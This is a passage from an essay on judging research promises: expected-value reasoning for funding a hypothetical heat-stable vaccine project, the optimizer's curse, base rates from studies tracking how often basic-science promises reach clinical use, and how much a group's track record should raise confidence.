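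### Uses that nobody has named

These calculations seem to favour the director's specific promise over the claim that understanding how cells survive drying will be useful somehow. But economists have a well-known argument for funding research without knowing its uses. In 1959 Richard Nelson argued that society should fund basic research until more of it would no longer be worth its cost to society. Private firms will stop sooner, because much of the benefit goes to other people.

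A vaccine company that paid for the laboratory could profit from the vaccine but would probably gain nothing from a better crop or face cream. If the vaccine is its only use for the research, the company expects 30 − 50 = −20. A government can count the benefits to everyone. If the same theory could lead to five separate uses, each with the same prospects as the vaccine, the government expects 5 × 30 − 50 = +100. It need not know what the uses are, although it does need some reason to think that there are about five of them. (The calculation assumes that the value of each use already allows for the cost of developing it.)

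Kenneth Arrow reached a similar conclusion in 1962. In the passage that Quotewise reproduces, he expects a free enterprise economy to invest too little in research, especially basic research, because research is risky, firms can capture only part of its value, and people can reuse knowledge without using it up. Patents and secrecy don't fully solve the problem, because the more a firm keeps the value of a discovery to itself, the further other people's use of it falls below what it should be. Nelson (2003) wrote that market innovation draws on a science base that is largely open and publicly funded.

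This is a good argument that somebody other than a private firm should pay for basic research, but it is much less help in choosing which research to fund. An essay published by OpenMind accepts that twentieth-century science brought many unexpected benefits, but objects that they are little guide to how much a government should spend or how it should divide the money between fields. The Cato Institute (2020), a think tank critical of public science funding, disputes the "linear model" in which government money leads to science, then technology, then economic growth. It attributes this model to Vannevar Bush, who in 1945 urged the American government to fund science in peacetime, and argues that the evidence did not support it even then. Nelson and Arrow could be right that firms underinvest in research even if the route from science to growth is much less direct than the model implies.

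A funder also has to ask how the possible uses depend on one another. The director's uses all depend on the same theory, which has a 20% chance of success. However many uses she lists, there is an 80% chance that the theory will fail and none will arrive. The table compares this with routes that each start from a different theory, with the same chance at every step.

| Number of routes | Chance of at least one use if each route has its own theory | Chance of at least one use if all share one theory |
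|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 3.0% | 2.9% |
| 10 | 14.0% | 10.8% |
| 50 | 53.0% | 19.6% |

The shared theory matters most if the routes are different ways to obtain the same benefit. If success on any one of ten routes would give the world a stable vaccine worth 2,000 units, and a second success would add nothing, the expected benefit is about 281 units when the routes rest on separate theories and about 217 when they share one. With a shared theory, adding more routes could not raise the expected benefit above 0.2 × 2,000 = 400 units, because the theory has a 0.2 chance of being right.

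If the routes lead to different uses, their expected benefits add up, whether or not they share a theory. Sharing a theory saves money, because the funder pays for it only once, but it also makes the estimate more sensitive to errors about that theory. If the theory's real chance of being right is 0.05 instead of 0.2, the expected benefit of ten separate uses falls from 300 to 75, so a long list of applications gives no protection against being wrong about the science.

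### Where do the numbers come from?

A sceptic will say that the funder made these probabilities up. This is a reasonable objection because errors in a chain of probabilities multiply. In the vaccine example, halving each of the four probabilities cuts the expected benefit from 30 units to about 2, while raising each by 50% increases it to about 152.

In *§14. The Evaluation of Exactitude*, Peirce describes a survey of the route from San Francisco to the Mission of Dolores. The surveyor measured one part of the distance very precisely and at great expense, but relied on a driver's guess for the other. Peirce argues that precision in one part wastes money while another part is so uncertain. Similarly, a careful estimate of the laboratory's costs doesn't make the whole calculation precise if nobody has any idea whether health services would adopt the vaccine. Nyrup also warns that the mathematics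 can make rough guesses look exact, and he doesn't claim that scientists would generally do better if they tried to maximise expected value.

A funder who doubts one of the probabilities can still use the formula to work out how high it would have to be for the project to break even. The vaccine project breaks even if the theory has a one-in-three chance of success, or about one in eleven (9%) if a perfect test is available in the first year. Biologists who can't agree whether the chance is 15% or 30% may still agree that it is above 9%, in which case their disagreement doesn't affect the decision to fund the project with the test. If the plausible range includes the break-even point, the funder knows it needs a better estimate of that probability.

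A funder that states no numbers but pays for all five years without a test is still acting as if the theory's chance were at least a third, provided it accepts the other estimates. Writing this figure down at least lets others disagree with it.

### Choosing the overestimates

Even if reviewers' errors cancel out on average, choosing the projects with the highest estimates introduces a bias. Suppose a hundred proposals are each really worth −20. Reviewers overestimate half of them by 40 and underestimate the rest by 40, so fifty appear to be worth +20 and fifty −60. The funder chooses the fifty estimated at +20 and loses 20 on each.

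When projects are ranked by their estimated value, the estimate for the top project tends to be too high. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. It is especially bad for distant promises, because estimates of their value are so uncertain. A project can reach the top of the list because it is excellent or because somebody has badly overestimated it, and the second explanation becomes more likely as the estimates become less reliable.

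The standard remedy is to move each estimate towards the average for comparable projects, and to move less reliable estimates further. If the projects' true values vary about as much as reviewers' errors do, a common statistical correction moves each estimate halfway, so an estimate of +20 in a group that averages −20 becomes 0. In the example, the proposals' true values don't differ at all, so the estimate should move all the way to −20. This requires knowing the average, which has to come from how often similar promises have come true.

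A funder who chooses by instinct is also subject to the curse, because the proposals that impress her most will tend to be the ones she has overrated, and she will have no figures to correct. The curse therefore does not justify dismissing these calculations altogether, although it is sometimes used to do so.

### Tiny chances of enormous benefits

Someone who wants money for an unlikely project can also claim a larger benefit. Suppose the director says that her research has a one-in-ten-million chance of preventing a catastrophe, and preventing it would be worth two billion units. The expected benefit is 200 units, far more than the 50 that the research costs. If the chance is one in a billion, the expected benefit is only 2. Hardly anyone could have evidence that distinguishes these two probabilities, yet the decision depends on which is right.

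One response is to ignore any chance of success below some threshold, such as one in a thousand. This rule would stop the director, but it would also lead a funder to reject a thousand independent projects that each have a one-in-ten-thousand chance, although the chance that at least one succeeds is nearly one in ten. People also have good reasons to insure against rare events. A small probability is no reason to reject a calculation if there is good evidence for that probability, such as how often similar events have happened.

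The funder would do better to ask why the director's estimate is one in ten million, and to ask the same about rival claims. If she chose the number only because she couldn't prove the chance was zero, every other applicant can do the same. A critic could claim a one-in-ten-million chance that her research would cause a catastrophe. The funder would then have to subtract one invented number from another, and might not know whether the result was positive.

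This doesn't settle what to do when there is only a little evidence for a tiny chance. Nyrup notes that maximising expected value isn't the only possible rule. A cautious funder could reject any project whose worst consequence would be unacceptably bad, or choose the project whose worst outcome is least bad. These rules protect against disasters that research might cause, but they give less weight to unlikely benefits, so they could also stop a funder from funding a worthwhile project that is unlikely to succeed.

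### What else could the money buy?

A positive expected value shows only that the project is better than leaving the money unspent. Nyrup calls a project with a non-negative expected gain "minimally" pursuit-worthy, and adds that this doesn't mean anyone should pursue it. It should be pursued only if it is also part of the best available set of projects.

With a perfect first-year test, the vaccine project has an expected cost of 10 + 0.2 × 40 = 18 units and an expected benefit of 30, or about 1.7 units of benefit per unit spent. Suppose the funder could instead buy refrigerators for clinics, which would give 2 units of benefit per unit spent by keeping the existing vaccine cold. The refrigerators are then the better choice, even though the research is worth funding on its own.

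Under Peirce's rule, the funder may still have good reason to pay for both the refrigerators and the laboratory. The first refrigerators would go to the clinics that need them most, and later ones would do less good. Once another refrigerator gives only 1.5 units of benefit per unit spent, the laboratory becomes the better use of the next unit.

Nyrup shows that ranking projects by benefit per unit of cost can go wrong when a project is expected to do harm. If two projects would each do 20 units of harm, the one that costs 10 scores −2 and the one that costs 40 scores −0.5, so the more expensive project looks better. He suggests fixing the budget first, then looking for the set of projects with the highest expected value. This also lets the funder account for projects that are worth more together than separately.

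Comparing alternatives can favour those whose benefits are easiest to estimate. Funders may keep choosing refrigerators over basic research because they know roughly what refrigerators do and can defend the numbers more easily. But if the director wants the funder to allow for benefits that are hard to measure, she should accept the same allowance for the alternatives, since clinics might also find unexpected uses for their refrigerators.

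### When nobody can give a probability

Sometimes even a rough range can't be estimated. In *Pursuitworthiness in the scheme of futures*, Virmajoki (2023) takes seriously the argument that nobody can predict a radically new idea, because describing it in advance would mean having already thought of it. He replies that people can still know useful things about the future of research. For example, they can't predict whether fusion power will be commercially useful, but they can expect current experiments to help them find out.

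Virmajoki proposes that philosophers compare scenarios, which describe possible futures and how they might come about. The aim is to prepare for several possibilities without saying which is most likely. He builds the scenarios from theories of how science changes, and his main example is a proposed particle accelerator, the Future Circular Collider. On Kuhn's theory, the collider might make the discoveries physicists expect, find nothing important, or produce failures that prepare the way for a revolution. If nobody builds it, physicists might try other approaches, such as very precise measurements at low energies. Structural realists, who think the mathematical structure of successful theories survives when the theories change, would expect more continuity and have less to say about a revolution that begins with failed experiments.

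He uses the scenarios more to test criteria for choosing research than to choose between projects. A rule that favours established programmes would work well if science develops steadily, but would leave scientists without alternatives in a crisis. He also discusses Baptiste Bedessem and Stéphanie Ruphy's argument that research on problems from outside science may be more likely to produce unexpected results, because it can lead researchers to study more varied things in less controlled conditions. If they are right, a funder that hopes for unforeseen uses has less reason to insist that scientists choose their own questions.

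A funder could adapt the method to the vaccine. In one scenario, cheap solar refrigerators reach every clinic and the new vaccine is hardly needed. In another, a war cuts off the electricity and a vaccine that survives heat saves many lives. In a third, manufacturers replace the injection with a skin patch that the protein can't protect. Comparing these scenarios might lead the funder to ask whether the protein would also stabilise other vaccines, since that would make the research useful in more scenarios.

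The weakness of this approach is that someone can always write a scenario in which a project turns out to be vital. Virmajoki says that some scenarios may be too far-fetched to matter, and that a scenario's importance doesn't depend in any simple way on its likelihood. That is reasonable for someone looking for possibilities that a criterion overlooks. But a funder with 50 units also has to decide how much to spend on preparing for the war and how much on refrigerators, which requires at least a rough idea of how likely the war is.

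## How often do promised applications arrive?

The funder has estimated the vaccine's chances step by step, but it also needs to know how often similar promises come true. Otherwise it can't correct its reviewers' overestimates, or tell whether 1.5% is a normal chance or a wildly optimistic one. Researchers have tried to measure this since the 1960s. Some results suggest that most basic research turns out to be useful, and others that about one promise in a hundred comes fully true. Much of the difference comes from where the researchers started counting.

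Backward tracing starts from a successful application, such as a drug that doctors now prescribe, and looks for the research behind it. Forward tracking starts from a set of promises or projects and counts how many led to a use.

Suppose a country funds 1,000 basic research projects, ten of which each lead to a new drug, and no drug appears without such a project behind it. Tracing the drugs backwards would show that all ten depended on basic research, while following the projects forwards would show that 1% of them led to a drug. If the country had funded 100,000 projects and got the same ten drugs, the first figure would still be 100%, but the second would fall to 0.01%. Only forward tracking can estimate the chance that a new project will succeed, because it also counts the projects that failed.

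Backward tracing is better at showing what kinds of research successful applications draw on. That matters to a government considering giving up basic research altogether, since in this example it would lose all ten drugs.

### Tracing successes backwards

In the 1960s the US Defense Department's Project Hindsight examined about 20 weapons systems and identified some 700 advances in science and technology that had contributed to them. Only 0.3% of these advances came from research without a practical aim. According to Greek and Greek (2010), in *Is the use of sentient animals in basic research justifiable?*, the project concluded that research with an end in mind improved technology far more effectively than research without one.

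TRACES, a 1968 study sponsored by the National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, supported the opposite conclusion. Its researchers traced the origins of five innovations, including the contraceptive pill and the video recorder, and attributed about 70% of the key events behind them to research with no practical mission.

Hindsight mostly covered the 20 years or so before each weapon, while TRACES went back about 50 years. Older contributions to a technology are more likely to be basic science, so the result of such a study depends on how far back it looks, and there is no obviously correct cutoff. The findings of each study also suited its sponsor.

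In 1976 Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps applied the method to medicine. With the help of specialists, they chose the ten most important advances in treating heart and lung disease and identified more than 500 key papers behind them. About 40% of these papers reported work done with no clinical aim. Greek and Greek, who oppose the use of sentient animals in basic research, contrast this figure with a 2003 study by Jonathan Grant, Liz Green and Barbara Mason. That study traced references back from work on the care of newborn babies and put the share of basic research at between 2% and 21%. Ioannidis (2006), in *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings*, also notes that other researchers have challenged Comroe and Dripps's methods and conclusions.

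The 40% figure, even if exactly right, is the share of basic research among papers that led to great advances. Comroe and Dripps didn't look for equally respectable papers from the same years that led to no such advance, so a funder can't use their figure to estimate the director's chances.

A more recent example comes from *Predicting translational progress in biomedical research*, which examined the papers behind the Nobel Prizes in medicine from 1995 to 2018. It found that clinical articles had later cited the original papers for every discovery except one, the work on circadian rhythm. The paper sensibly uses this result to check that counting clinical citations doesn't overlook the most fundamental work. The result doesn't show that fundamental work nearly always reaches the clinic, because the Nobel committees pick discoveries whose importance has already become clear.

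### Number theory before cryptography

The favourite anecdote about useless research that became useful is a backward trace with a sample of one. In 1940 the English mathematician G. H. Hardy wrote in *A Mathematician's Apology* that nobody had found a warlike purpose for number theory, and that nobody seemed likely to for many years. In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman built a cipher out of it, now called RSA, which people went on to use for protecting messages and payments. (Clifford Cocks had found an equivalent method at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, in 1973, but the agency kept it secret.)

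Small numbers are enough to show how the cipher works. A bank multiplies two primes, 3 and 11, and publishes the product, 33, together with the exponent 3. A customer who wants to send the number 4 cubes it, divides the result, 64, by 33, and sends the remainder, 31. The bank raises 31 to the power of 7, divides by 33, and gets back the 4 as the remainder. A theorem that Leonhard Euler published in 1763, extending one that Pierre de Fermat stated in 1640, guarantees that raising to the power of 7 undoes the cubing. Anyone who can split 33 into 3 and 11 can work out the 7, but real keys use primes so large that no ordinary computer can recover them from the product in a reasonable time.

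The story shows that a use can arrive centuries after the research, and that leading experts may not foresee it. Research with no foreseeable use may therefore still turn out to have one, and a funder who rejected it solely on the assumption that it never would be useful would be making a mistake.

The story of number theory doesn't show how often mathematics later finds a use, because people retell the successes and not the stories of theorems that are still unused. To find out how often it happens, someone would have to take, say, every paper in a mathematics journal from 1900 and check which ones anybody has used since.

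The story is also poor evidence about promises, because nobody made one. Fermat didn't ask for money by saying that his theorem would protect bank payments, and Hardy expected number theory to have no practical use. At most, the story supports the director's claim that understanding tends to be useful somehow. Even for that claim, it is unclear how much the world would have lost if Fermat and Euler had worked on something else. RSA needs only a small and fairly elementary part of number theory, and mathematicians who wanted a cipher in the 1970s might have worked that part out themselves.

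### Following promises forwards

Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Ntzani and Ioannidis (2003), in *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications*, started from the promises. They searched six leading journals for articles from 1979 to 1983 which clearly stated that the technology under study held new promise for treating or preventing disease. The journals were *Science*, *Nature*, *Cell*, the *Journal of Biological Chemistry*, the *Journal of Experimental Medicine* and the *Journal of Clinical Investigation*. They found 101 such articles and looked for what had become of each technology by October 2002:

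- 27 had reached at least one published randomized trial, in which chance decides which patients get the treatment.
- 19 had at least one randomized trial with a favourable result.
- 5 had a licence for clinical use.
- 1 was in extensive use for its licensed purpose.

With this design, nobody could forget the failures or rewrite the promises afterwards, because every promise was in print before anyone knew the outcome. The sample is still unusual, because editors of leading journals had chosen these articles, which should have made them better than average. But the scientists had also chosen to announce a medical use, and people who do that may be more optimistic than their colleagues. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

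With so few successes, luck matters too. If the 101 articles were a random sample of similar promises, a standard 95% interval would run from about 2% to 11% for the share that gains a licence, and from 0.2% to about 5% for the share that reaches extensive use.

Industry involvement in the original research was the strongest predictor of a clinical trial. Technologies moved into clinical testing about eight times as fast when one of the authors worked for a company (95% interval 3 to 19). Ioannidis (2004), in *Materializing research promises*, infers that companies mostly develop research they have taken part in from the beginning, and seldom pick up what universities discover without them.

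That would be discouraging for the director, who plans to hand her recipe to a manufacturer at the end. But the figures don't show that adding a company scientist to a project speeds it up. Companies may join the projects that already look easiest to develop, in which case an industrial partner is more a sign of a good prospect than a cause of one. Either way, a funder could reasonably treat a partner as a good sign, as long as the company joined for its own reasons and not because the grant required a partner.

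Ioannidis suggests that the success rate may be low because clinical researchers failed to develop good discoveries, or because basic scientists claimed too much too early. The count is consistent with either explanation. The cause makes little difference to a funder deciding how much to believe a new promise, but it would matter a lot to one trying to raise the rate.

### Uses that the count leaves out

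A count of licences misses some benefits. The researchers would not have counted a face cream that used one of the 101 technologies as a success. They would also have missed any licence granted after 2002, and any benefit that came from better understanding of a disease rather than from the technology itself.

London and Kimmelman (2015), in *Why clinical translation cannot succeed without failure*, make a stronger version of this point. They argue that failed drugs help scientists understand both diseases and treatments. They add that if experts are truly uncertain whether new treatments are better than the standard ones, and their uncertainty rests on accurate evidence, the new treatments should turn out worse about as often as better. If every trial in a field succeeded, researchers would be testing only treatments they already knew to work.

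This is a good reason not to treat every failure as a mistake, but it doesn't justify the promises, because the 101 articles announced treatments.

The count also doesn't measure how much each success was worth. Suppose the one technology in extensive use was worth 200 times the average cost of the 101 lines of research. The whole set would then have been worth about twice its cost, even though the other 100 promises had not come fully true. But some licensed treatments might have arrived anyway from another laboratory, in which case the count overstates the original research's contribution.

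### The time that successes took

The 2003 study found that if no human study of a technology had been published within 10 to 12 years, researchers were unlikely to test it in people later. A 2008 follow-up by Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Ioannidis and two colleagues is better known for reporting a delay of 24 years. The figures are compatible because they measure different things.

The 2008 study covered 32 treatments, each of which was claimed to work in at least one article from 1990 to 2004 that had collected 1,000 or more citations. It measured the time from the first publication or patent describing how to prepare, isolate or synthesise each treatment to the first such highly cited article. According to passages from the study quoted by Science-Based Medicine, a medical blog, the median was 24 years, and the middle half of the treatments took between 14 and 44 years. Measured from the first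 description of any similar agent, the median was 27 years.

So this was backward tracing, and it measured delays only for treatments that became famous. A funder who hears that treatments take 24 years can't conclude that the vaccine will arrive if she waits that long, because most promised applications have not arrived and so are left out of the average.

Later research contradicted the famous article's claims about some treatments on the list, or found smaller effects. The median delay for those treatments was 44 years, against about 17 for the rest. They included vitamin E and oestrogens, which had been available for decades before anyone claimed that they greatly improved survival. The researchers advised extra caution about claims of large benefits from old treatments. Although a long delay can mean that a discovery was ahead of its time, in this sample it more often preceded a claim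 that didn't hold up.

*The Answer Is 17 Years, What Is the Question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) reviewed 23 papers that measured delays in medical research. Few of the papers were comparable, because the researchers had measured different things between different points. Anyone who quotes a typical delay should therefore state its start and end points.

### Larger and newer counts

Later studies have mostly counted therapies tested in animals, which is a step closer to patients than much of the research in the 2003 sample. *Identifying and understanding factors that affect the translation of therapies* (Lalu, Montroy and colleagues, 2020) describes one in which Daniel Hackam and Donald Redelmeier examined 76 animal studies published in seven leading journals between 1980 and 2000. Of these, 42 led to trials in people and 8, about 10%, to an approved treatment. But only studies with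 more than 500 citations were included, and scientists cite a paper more when it leads to further work. A funder can't know in advance which papers will be cited that often, so 10% is probably too high an estimate for a newly promised application.

*Analysis of animal-to-human translation* (Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues, 2024), the largest review across different diseases, took therapies from 122 published reviews. At least ten years had passed since the first animal experiment for 281 of these therapies. Half of the 281 had reached a study in people, 40% a randomized trial, and 5% regulatory approval. The median time from the first animal experiment was 5 years for therapies that reached a study in people, 7 years for those that reached a randomized trial, and 10 years for those that were approved.

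The early steps were thus fairly easy to pass and the last one very hard. For therapies with at least five animal studies, 79% of the animal studies, about 61% of the clinical studies and 50% of the randomized trials had positive results. Ineichen and colleagues think so few therapies were approved most likely because many of the animal studies and early clinical trials were badly designed, for example because researchers knew which patients or animals had received the treatment. The funder in the vaccine example gained a lot from a reliable first-year test, but with tests as weak as these it would have kept paying for most of the failures.

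Ioannidis cites a study of 1,026 agents that scientists had tested against stroke in animals. The agents that went on to human testing had reduced brain damage in animals by about as much as the agents that didn't.

The 5% figure also has problems. Ineichen and colleagues found their therapies in reviews about translation, which scientists may be more likely to write in fields where something has already reached patients. In about 31% of the therapies that had reached people, the first recorded animal experiment came after the first clinical trial, so those treatments can't have begun with the animal work. People also repeat the figure loosely. *The 5% Problem*, a survey of works that cite Ineichen and colleagues' review, describes the figure as the share of interventions succeeding in animals that later gain approval, but the review also counted therapies that hadn't been required to succeed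 in animals.

The newest forward count is *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* (Entwistle, Cowey and colleagues, September 2026). It collected 1,257 studies from 1990 to 2010 that tested treatments for acute injuries, such as burns and spinal damage, in small animals. About 20% of the studies led to trials in people. Of the 83 drugs with enough clinical data to classify, only 3 (3.6%) were new kinds of drug approved for the injury studied in the animals.

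The 3.6% success rate covers only the 83 drugs that came from the 20% of studies that had already led to trials, though Entwistle and colleagues call it the true rate for new therapies in this field. The rate for everything that scientists tried in animals must be lower. Multiplying 3.6% by 20% wouldn't give that rate, because 3.6% is a share of drugs and 20% is a share of studies.

Another 29 of the 83 drugs had approval for some other condition. They include statins and the antibiotic minocycline, which doctors were prescribing for other reasons before most of this injury research took place. The injury researchers did not discover those drugs, so their approvals are not examples of the unforeseen uses that the director hopes for.

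Approval didn't guarantee a benefit, either. One of the three successes was growth hormone for burns. In one trial with intensive-care patients, 44% of those who received growth hormone died, compared with 18% of those who didn't. If the funder's "value of the application" means the health that a treatment adds, an approved drug can have a negative value.

The choice of which promises to follow up matters as much as the definition of success. Bailey and Balls (2020), in *Clinical impact of high-profile animal-based research reported in the UK national press*, followed up the animal research "breakthroughs" that British newspapers reported in 1995, so their sample was the stories that journalists found exciting. Lalu and colleagues planned to repeat the 2003 study with articles from 1995 to 2015, but to count even an unapproved therapy as a success if it had done well in a mid-stage trial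 and any later trials. Under a similar rule, the 2003 study would have had closer to 19 successes than 5.

### When any link to a patent counts

Economists have tried to measure usefulness more broadly using patents. In 2017 Danielle Li, Pierre Azoulay and Bhaven Sampat examined about 365,000 grants that the US National Institutes of Health awarded between 1980 and 2007. About 10% of the grants led directly to a patent, and about 30% produced an article that a patent later cited. Grants for basic research were about as likely to produce such an article as grants for applied research.

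This is forward tracking, because the total includes the grants that led to nothing, and it is some of the best evidence for the view that basic research is useful in ways nobody planned. But research cited in a patent may never be put to use. Companies patent many things they never sell, and an inventor may cite a paper as background without having needed it.

In the same year Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones linked 4.8 million American patents to 32 million research articles. A paper cited by a patent is one step away from it, an older paper cited by that paper is two steps away, and so on. They found that 80% of papers with at least one citation connect to some later patent, typically two to four steps away, and that 61% of patents connect back to a paper.

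The 80% figure leaves out papers that nobody cited. It also depends on how quickly links multiply in any large network. If every article cites 30 others, a patent that cites one article is linked to up to 900 articles at the third step, and most of them probably made no difference to the invention.

The less the director promises, the more often comparable promises have been kept. The rate is about 1% for a treatment in wide use, about 30% for a citation in somebody's patent, and perhaps 80% if a chain of citations is enough. A funder who hears that most research turns out to be useful should ask which of these outcomes the speaker counts as useful.

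### Base rates for a careful funder

The table gives the rates that a funder could start from. They measure different things, and only the 2003 study started from explicit promises.

| Where the count starts | What counts as success | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 101 promises in leading journals (Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues) | A randomized trial | 27% |
| The same 101 promises | A licence | 5% |
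| The same 101 promises | Extensive use | 1% |
| 76 highly cited animal studies (Hackam and Redelmeier) | Approval | 10% |
| 281 therapies, ten years or more after the first animal test (Ineichen and colleagues) | Approval | 5% |
| 83 injury drugs already in human trials (Entwistle and colleagues) | First drug of its kind approved for the tested injury | 4% |
| About 365,000 medical research grants (Li and colleagues) | A patent cites a resulting article | 30% |

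In the vaccine estimate, the funder gave the theory a 20% chance of success and the later steps a combined chance of 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 7.5%. The articles in the 2003 study already had a finding to report, so they are comparable to the director's project after its theory has succeeded. By that standard 7.5% is optimistic, since 5% of the technologies in the study gained a licence and 1% came into extensive use.

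The difference can change the decision. With a perfect first-year test, the project breaks even if the later steps have a combined 4.5% chance of success. At 5%, the project is worth −10 + 0.2 × (0.05 × 2,000 − 40) = +2 units. At 1%, even a theory that passed the test would have an expected benefit of only 20 units, less than the 40 units of further spending, so the funder shouldn't begin.

The director could answer that her project doesn't belong with these cases, because most of the 101 articles concerned new treatments and she wants to stabilise a vaccine that already works. The choice of reference class, the set of comparable past cases used to estimate a probability, can matter a great deal. In the review by Ineichen and colleagues, the approval rate was 1% for diseases of the circulatory system and 20% for cancer, although the cancer figure rests on only 15 therapies. Her objection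 is reasonable, but she should then say which past projects hers does resemble and find out how they ended. If she can't, the funder should move its estimate part of the way towards the general rate and let her argue for the remaining difference.

The figures from medicine apply poorly to other fields. A new drug has to work in a human body and then satisfy a regulator, while a software company can adopt a published algorithm the next day. Applications of mathematics may take longer than those of medicine. Ahmadpour and Jones found mathematics among the fields furthest from patents, and a 12-year cutoff would have excluded RSA, which came three centuries after some of the mathematics it uses. Other fields also lack medicine's public registers of trials and licences, which is probably one reason so few people have tracked promises in those fields from the time they were made.

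The method applies to other fields much better than the numbers do. A funder in any field can take the proposals it received 15 or 20 years ago, list what each one promised, and ask someone with no stake in the answer to check what happened. It should decide beforehand what will count as a use, and it should include the proposals it rejected. If their promises came true about as often as those of the funded proposals, its money may have made little difference.

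A small or young field may have no successes, which is weaker evidence against it than it sounds. If 20 independent promises have all had enough time and none has come true, the real success rate could still be as high as 14%, since at that rate 20 failures in a row would happen about one time in twenty. Promises that are not yet due shouldn't count as successes or failures. If none of a field's promises are due yet, it has no base rate of its own, so its supporters have to use one from elsewhere and defend the comparison.

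## How much does a track record support a new promise?

Base rates describe the average promise, and the director thinks hers is better than average. Her group once found an enzyme that manufacturers now put in washing powder, so she asks the funder to trust the group again, much as Sequent pointed to its founders' records. Her argument is:

1. The group has succeeded before.
2. The new project is the same kind of work.
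3. Success at this kind of work depends on something lasting, such as the group's skill or judgement.
4. Therefore the new promise deserves more credence than the same promise from an unknown group.

Even the first premise needs checking, because the director may have left out projects that failed. Fischer warns that people who assess past research may judge it by present standards. A group that spent years on a treatment for a disease that has since disappeared may have chosen well at the time. Counting publications isn't a safe way to measure success either. Fischer cites Remco Heesen's point that scientists have an incentive to produce more results and spend less time making sure others can reproduce them.

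The second premise is doubtful here. Finding an enzyme that removes stains and finding a protein that protects vaccines both take good biochemistry, but unlike washing powder, a vaccine containing the protein would have to pass a clinical trial.

### What one success is worth

Suppose that 5% of promises like the director's come true, which was the share of technologies in the 2003 study that gained a licence. Each group has its own long-run success rate, which the funder can't observe. Statisticians often describe how such rates vary between groups with a Beta distribution, which has two parameters, a and b. The average rate is a/(a + b). After a group has had s successes in n attempts, the estimate of its rate becomes

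(a + s) / (a + b + n).

The funder begins as if it had already watched the group make a + b attempts and succeed in a of them. If groups differ little, a = 1 and b = 19 might be reasonable, and with 20 imaginary attempts, one real success changes the funder's estimate only slightly. If groups differ greatly, with most having almost no chance of success and a few having a very good one, a = 0.1 and b = 1.9 might be better. The average is still 5%, but there are only two imaginary attempts, so one real success raises the estimate much more.

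| The group's record | Estimate if groups differ little | Estimate if groups differ greatly |
|---|---|---|
| No attempts | 5% | 5% |
| One success in one attempt | 9.5% | 36.7% |
| Three successes in four attempts | 16.7% | 51.7% |
| One success in ten attempts | 6.7% | 9.2% |
| One failure in one attempt | 4.8% | 3.3% |

The same enzyme therefore makes the new promise either nearly twice or about seven times as likely to be kept. A single success raises the estimate by the variance of the groups' success rates divided by their average. If all groups had the same rate, the variance would be zero, and even a long run of successes would be luck and wouldn't raise the estimate.

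The director's silence about failures also matters. If her group had nine other projects that failed, the estimate in the last column falls from 36.7% to 9.2%, and the two columns nearly match. Asking for a full list of past projects may therefore help the funder more than a long argument about how much talent varies.

The funder can also account for doubt that making washing powder is the same kind of work as making vaccines. Suppose it sees a 30% chance that the ability behind the enzyme also determines success with vaccines, and a 70% chance that the two are unrelated. Its estimate after one success is then 0.3 × 9.5% + 0.7 × 5% = 6.4% if groups differ little, or 14.5% if they differ greatly.

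These changes are large enough to affect the decision. With a perfect first-year test and a 5% chance that the steps after the theory would succeed, the vaccine project was worth +2 units. If the group's record raised that 5% to 9.5%, the project would be worth about +20.

The funder could find out how much groups vary by taking all the groups that succeeded at their first attempt and counting how many succeeded at their second. This doesn't require measuring talent directly. A repeat rate of about 10% would fit the middle column, and about 37% would fit the last.

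A group's first success may help cause its second by bringing in money and good students. A funder that only wants to predict success can ignore this, but one deciding whom to fund should consider that the same money might have done as much for an unknown group.

### Does success last?

Most of the evidence about whether scientists keep succeeding concerns citations. In 2016 Roberta Sinatra and colleagues studied the careers of 2,887 physicists, along with scientists in other fields, and found that a scientist's most-cited paper was equally likely to come at any point in their sequence of papers. Researchers call this the random impact rule.

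The rule concerns when a scientist's best paper appears. It doesn't show that success is luck, because some scientists could still write better papers than others throughout their careers. Sinatra and colleagues proposed that a paper's citations after ten years equal p × Q, where p is the luck of the individual paper and Q is a constant for each scientist. If they are right, a success 20 years ago is about as informative about Q as one last year.

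*Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) tested the same model on artists as well as scientists and found that it fitted the data significantly better than a model in which only luck varies. A high Q requires consistently strong work, so one hit wasn't enough. Christopher Nolan had the highest Q of any film director because he had made many high-impact films. The laboratory's director has one enzyme, so on this model she can claim much less.

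Other research suggests that the lasting part isn't entirely constant. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) describes periods in which people's work has unusually high impact. These typically last about five years or cover a fifth of a scientist's output. A funder who meets a group at the end of such a streak will expect too much from the group.

The random impact rule also has exceptions. *Scientific elite revisited* (2020) found that future Nobel laureates did outstanding work early, and that their prize-winning papers didn't fall at random points in their careers, although their other top papers did. Since the sample includes only winners, it can't show how often an outstanding start leads to a prize. In *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2024), the rule held in every sample except the one that lined up careers by the year of tenure, so a change in incentives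 may affect when people do their best work.

The choice of measure also matters. *Quantifying the dynamics of peak innovation in scientific careers* (2023) scored papers by how far they drew attention away from the work they had built on. By this measure, the timing of computer scientists' and physicists' best papers was not entirely random.

A more basic objection is that Q may not measure talent. In a simple model of citation, a scientist picks a few papers at random, cites them, and copies some of their references. Papers that already have citations therefore gain more, whatever their quality. The original version of this model couldn't explain the 2016 findings, but *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) argues that an improved version could. If so, success in science might be completely random, even though some scientists have many more highly cited papers than others.

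I find the evidence for some lasting difference fairly persuasive, but it concerns attention from other scientists. It would give more support to a promise that people will read the director's next paper than to a promise that they will use her protein.

### When success brings success

Credit tends to go to people who already have it, which the sociologist Robert Merton called the Matthew effect. To separate this from ability, researchers compare applicants whose scores fell just above and just below the cutoff for a grant. The two groups should be about equally good, so the grant probably caused any later gap between them.

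In 2018 Thijs Bol, Mathijs de Vaan and Arnout van de Rijt compared scientists who had narrowly won an early-career grant in the Netherlands with those who had narrowly missed it. In the eight years after the grant decision, the winners received more than twice as much research funding as the losers, partly because the losers applied for other grants less often. A funder who saw only the two groups' later records would have thought the winners were much better scientists.

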